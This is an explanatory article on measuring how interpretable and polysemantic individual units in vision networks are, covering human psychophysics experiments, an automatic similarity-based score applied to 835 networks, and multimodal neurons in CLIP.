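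Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task as Borowski and colleagues, again with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. In the main experiment, Zimmermann's group took 84 random units from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. They recorded more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses, covering 767 units, passed all the quality checks.

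With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and the ViTs than on GoogLeNet, although those models are years newer and classify images more accurately. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. With synthetic images, people scored higher on Robust ResNet-50 than on any other model except GoogLeNet.

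The scores come from units that Zimmermann and colleagues chose by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so units in narrow layers were more likely to be selected than units in wide ones. This gives each layer equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing models. But if polysemantic units made up a larger share of a network's wide late layers than of its narrow early ones, the sample would contain too few of them.

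The main experiment also used the easiest test images, those with the most extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with test images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Even at the 99th percentile, people did much worse with photographs and were close to guessing with synthetic images. In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 rank above that level. A unit's nine top images are evidently a poor guide to how it responds to the rest.

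One explanation for the drop in performance is that the units respond to something else at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations, found a single peak with a smooth tail, and concluded that the units should behave similarly on the new test images. But a single peak could still have several causes. In the invented cat-and-car unit, cats and cars both give an activation of 1, so they would form one peak. The drop could therefore come from further meanings, or from weak and partial versions of a single one.

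### An automatic score for 835 networks

The human experiment cost at least $12,000. To cover more units, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people, and works as follows:

1. Take a set $E^+$ of images that activate the unit strongly and a set $E^-$ of images that activate it weakly.
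2. Take two new images, $q^+$ with a high activation and $q^-$ with a low one.
3. For each new image, compute its average similarity $s$ to each set, and subtract: $\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$.
4. Turn the difference between $\Delta(q^+)$ and $\Delta(q^-)$ into a probability of choosing correctly, and average this over 20 pairs of new images.

The probability is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

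The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16. Since the similarities lie between −1 and 1, this value couldn't produce a probability above about 0.65, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The program probably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it.

Across the 767 units, the score's correlation with people's performance was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the limited number of answers per unit allows. To test the score's predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, leaving out units that people had already judged. In a new experiment with 236 participants, people did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with random units in between.

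Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Most networks had fairly similar average scores, with larger differences at the two ends of the ranking. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The same relation appeared during training, so differences in architecture don't fully explain it.

A layer's position and width also affected the score. The 2023 study had found little relation with position for most models, but it tested only a few units per layer. Position and width are hard to separate in an ordinary network because deeper layers tend to be wider. The stages of ResNet-50, for example, widen from 256 to 2,048 units.

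### Low interpretability is not polysemanticity

A unit can be polysemantic and easy to interpret by these scores. Suppose a unit has several equally common meanings, and a participant recognizes the subject of a test image if it appears among the nine reference images and otherwise guesses. With $k$ meanings, the reference images miss the subject with probability $(1-1/k)^9$, so the expected share of correct answers is

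$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^9.$$

The automatic score behaves differently because it averages over the reference images. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.6 if they show the same subject and 0.2 otherwise, and the reference images divide evenly among the meanings. Dividing by 0.16 then gives the scores in the last column:

| Meanings | Correct answers by people | Automatic score |
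|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 81% | 0.56 |

People would hardly notice a second meaning in this task, because the reference images show both subjects. The automatic score falls much more, but it also falls for pure units whose images look different from one another. If images of a single subject had a similarity of only 0.4, a pure unit would score 0.78, the same as the unit with two meanings. Curve detectors might be such units, since their top images can show quite different objects.

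A score near 0.99 still makes it unlikely that a unit's strongest responses divide evenly between two unrelated subjects, although the unit may respond to something else at lower activations. A low score makes a unit worth inspecting more closely. Interpretability falls as accuracy rises, but this could mean either that better classifiers have more polysemantic units or that their units respond to patterns people find harder to recognize.

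Human judgements of AlexNet also leave it unclear how many units are polysemantic. Bau and colleagues asked people whether a short phrase described what a unit responds to. People accepted a phrase for 194 of the 256 units in conv5 (76%) and 126 of the 256 in conv2 (49%). The other units could be polysemantic, or they could detect something hard to put into words, which seems especially likely in conv2. A unit with an accepted phrase could still have a second meaning.

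A better comparison would measure interpretability and polysemanticity separately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does this with one score for how easily people can see a common theme in a unit's examples and another for whether the examples contain several distinct meanings, and it tests the scores against people's judgements. A polysemanticity score could be compared across networks, but turning it into a share of polysemantic units would still require a cut-off and some hand-checked units to justify it. The interpretability scores for 835 networks do not show what share of units are polysemantic.

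### Units that join pictures and words

Networks also differ in which stimuli they can sensibly treat as related. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, one unit responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, either drawn or in costume. Other units respond to particular public figures, or to subjects such as Pokémon and Lego.

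The images that activate the Spider-Man unit look less alike than cats and cars do, but the unit is better described as multifaceted than polysemantic because they all relate to spiders or to a character named after them. CLIP's training favors connecting these images, since their captions often contain the same word. An ImageNet classifier is trained without captions, so if one of its units responded to both spiders and a man in a red and blue costume, a shared concept would be much harder to offer as the explanation.

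This makes it hard to apply one automatic test to both kinds of network. A program that compares shapes and textures would probably split the images for the Spider-Man unit into several clusters and classify the unit as polysemantic. A program that compares CLIP embeddings might keep the images together, but it would be using CLIP's own associations to judge whether a CLIP unit is pure.

The 2023 experiment with human participants found that CLIP's units were not clearly easier to interpret, on average, than those of other networks. In both CLIP models, however, units in later layers were easier to interpret than units in earlier layers. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

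A unit that responds to several forms of one subject may also respond to other things. Goh and colleagues found that some units in CLIP behave distinctly differently at medium and strong activations. Such a unit could respond to one subject when strongly active and to a broader or unrelated group of things when moderately active. Checking the Spider-Man unit for this would mean also sorting photographs that activate it moderately, to see whether they still have anything to do with spiders.
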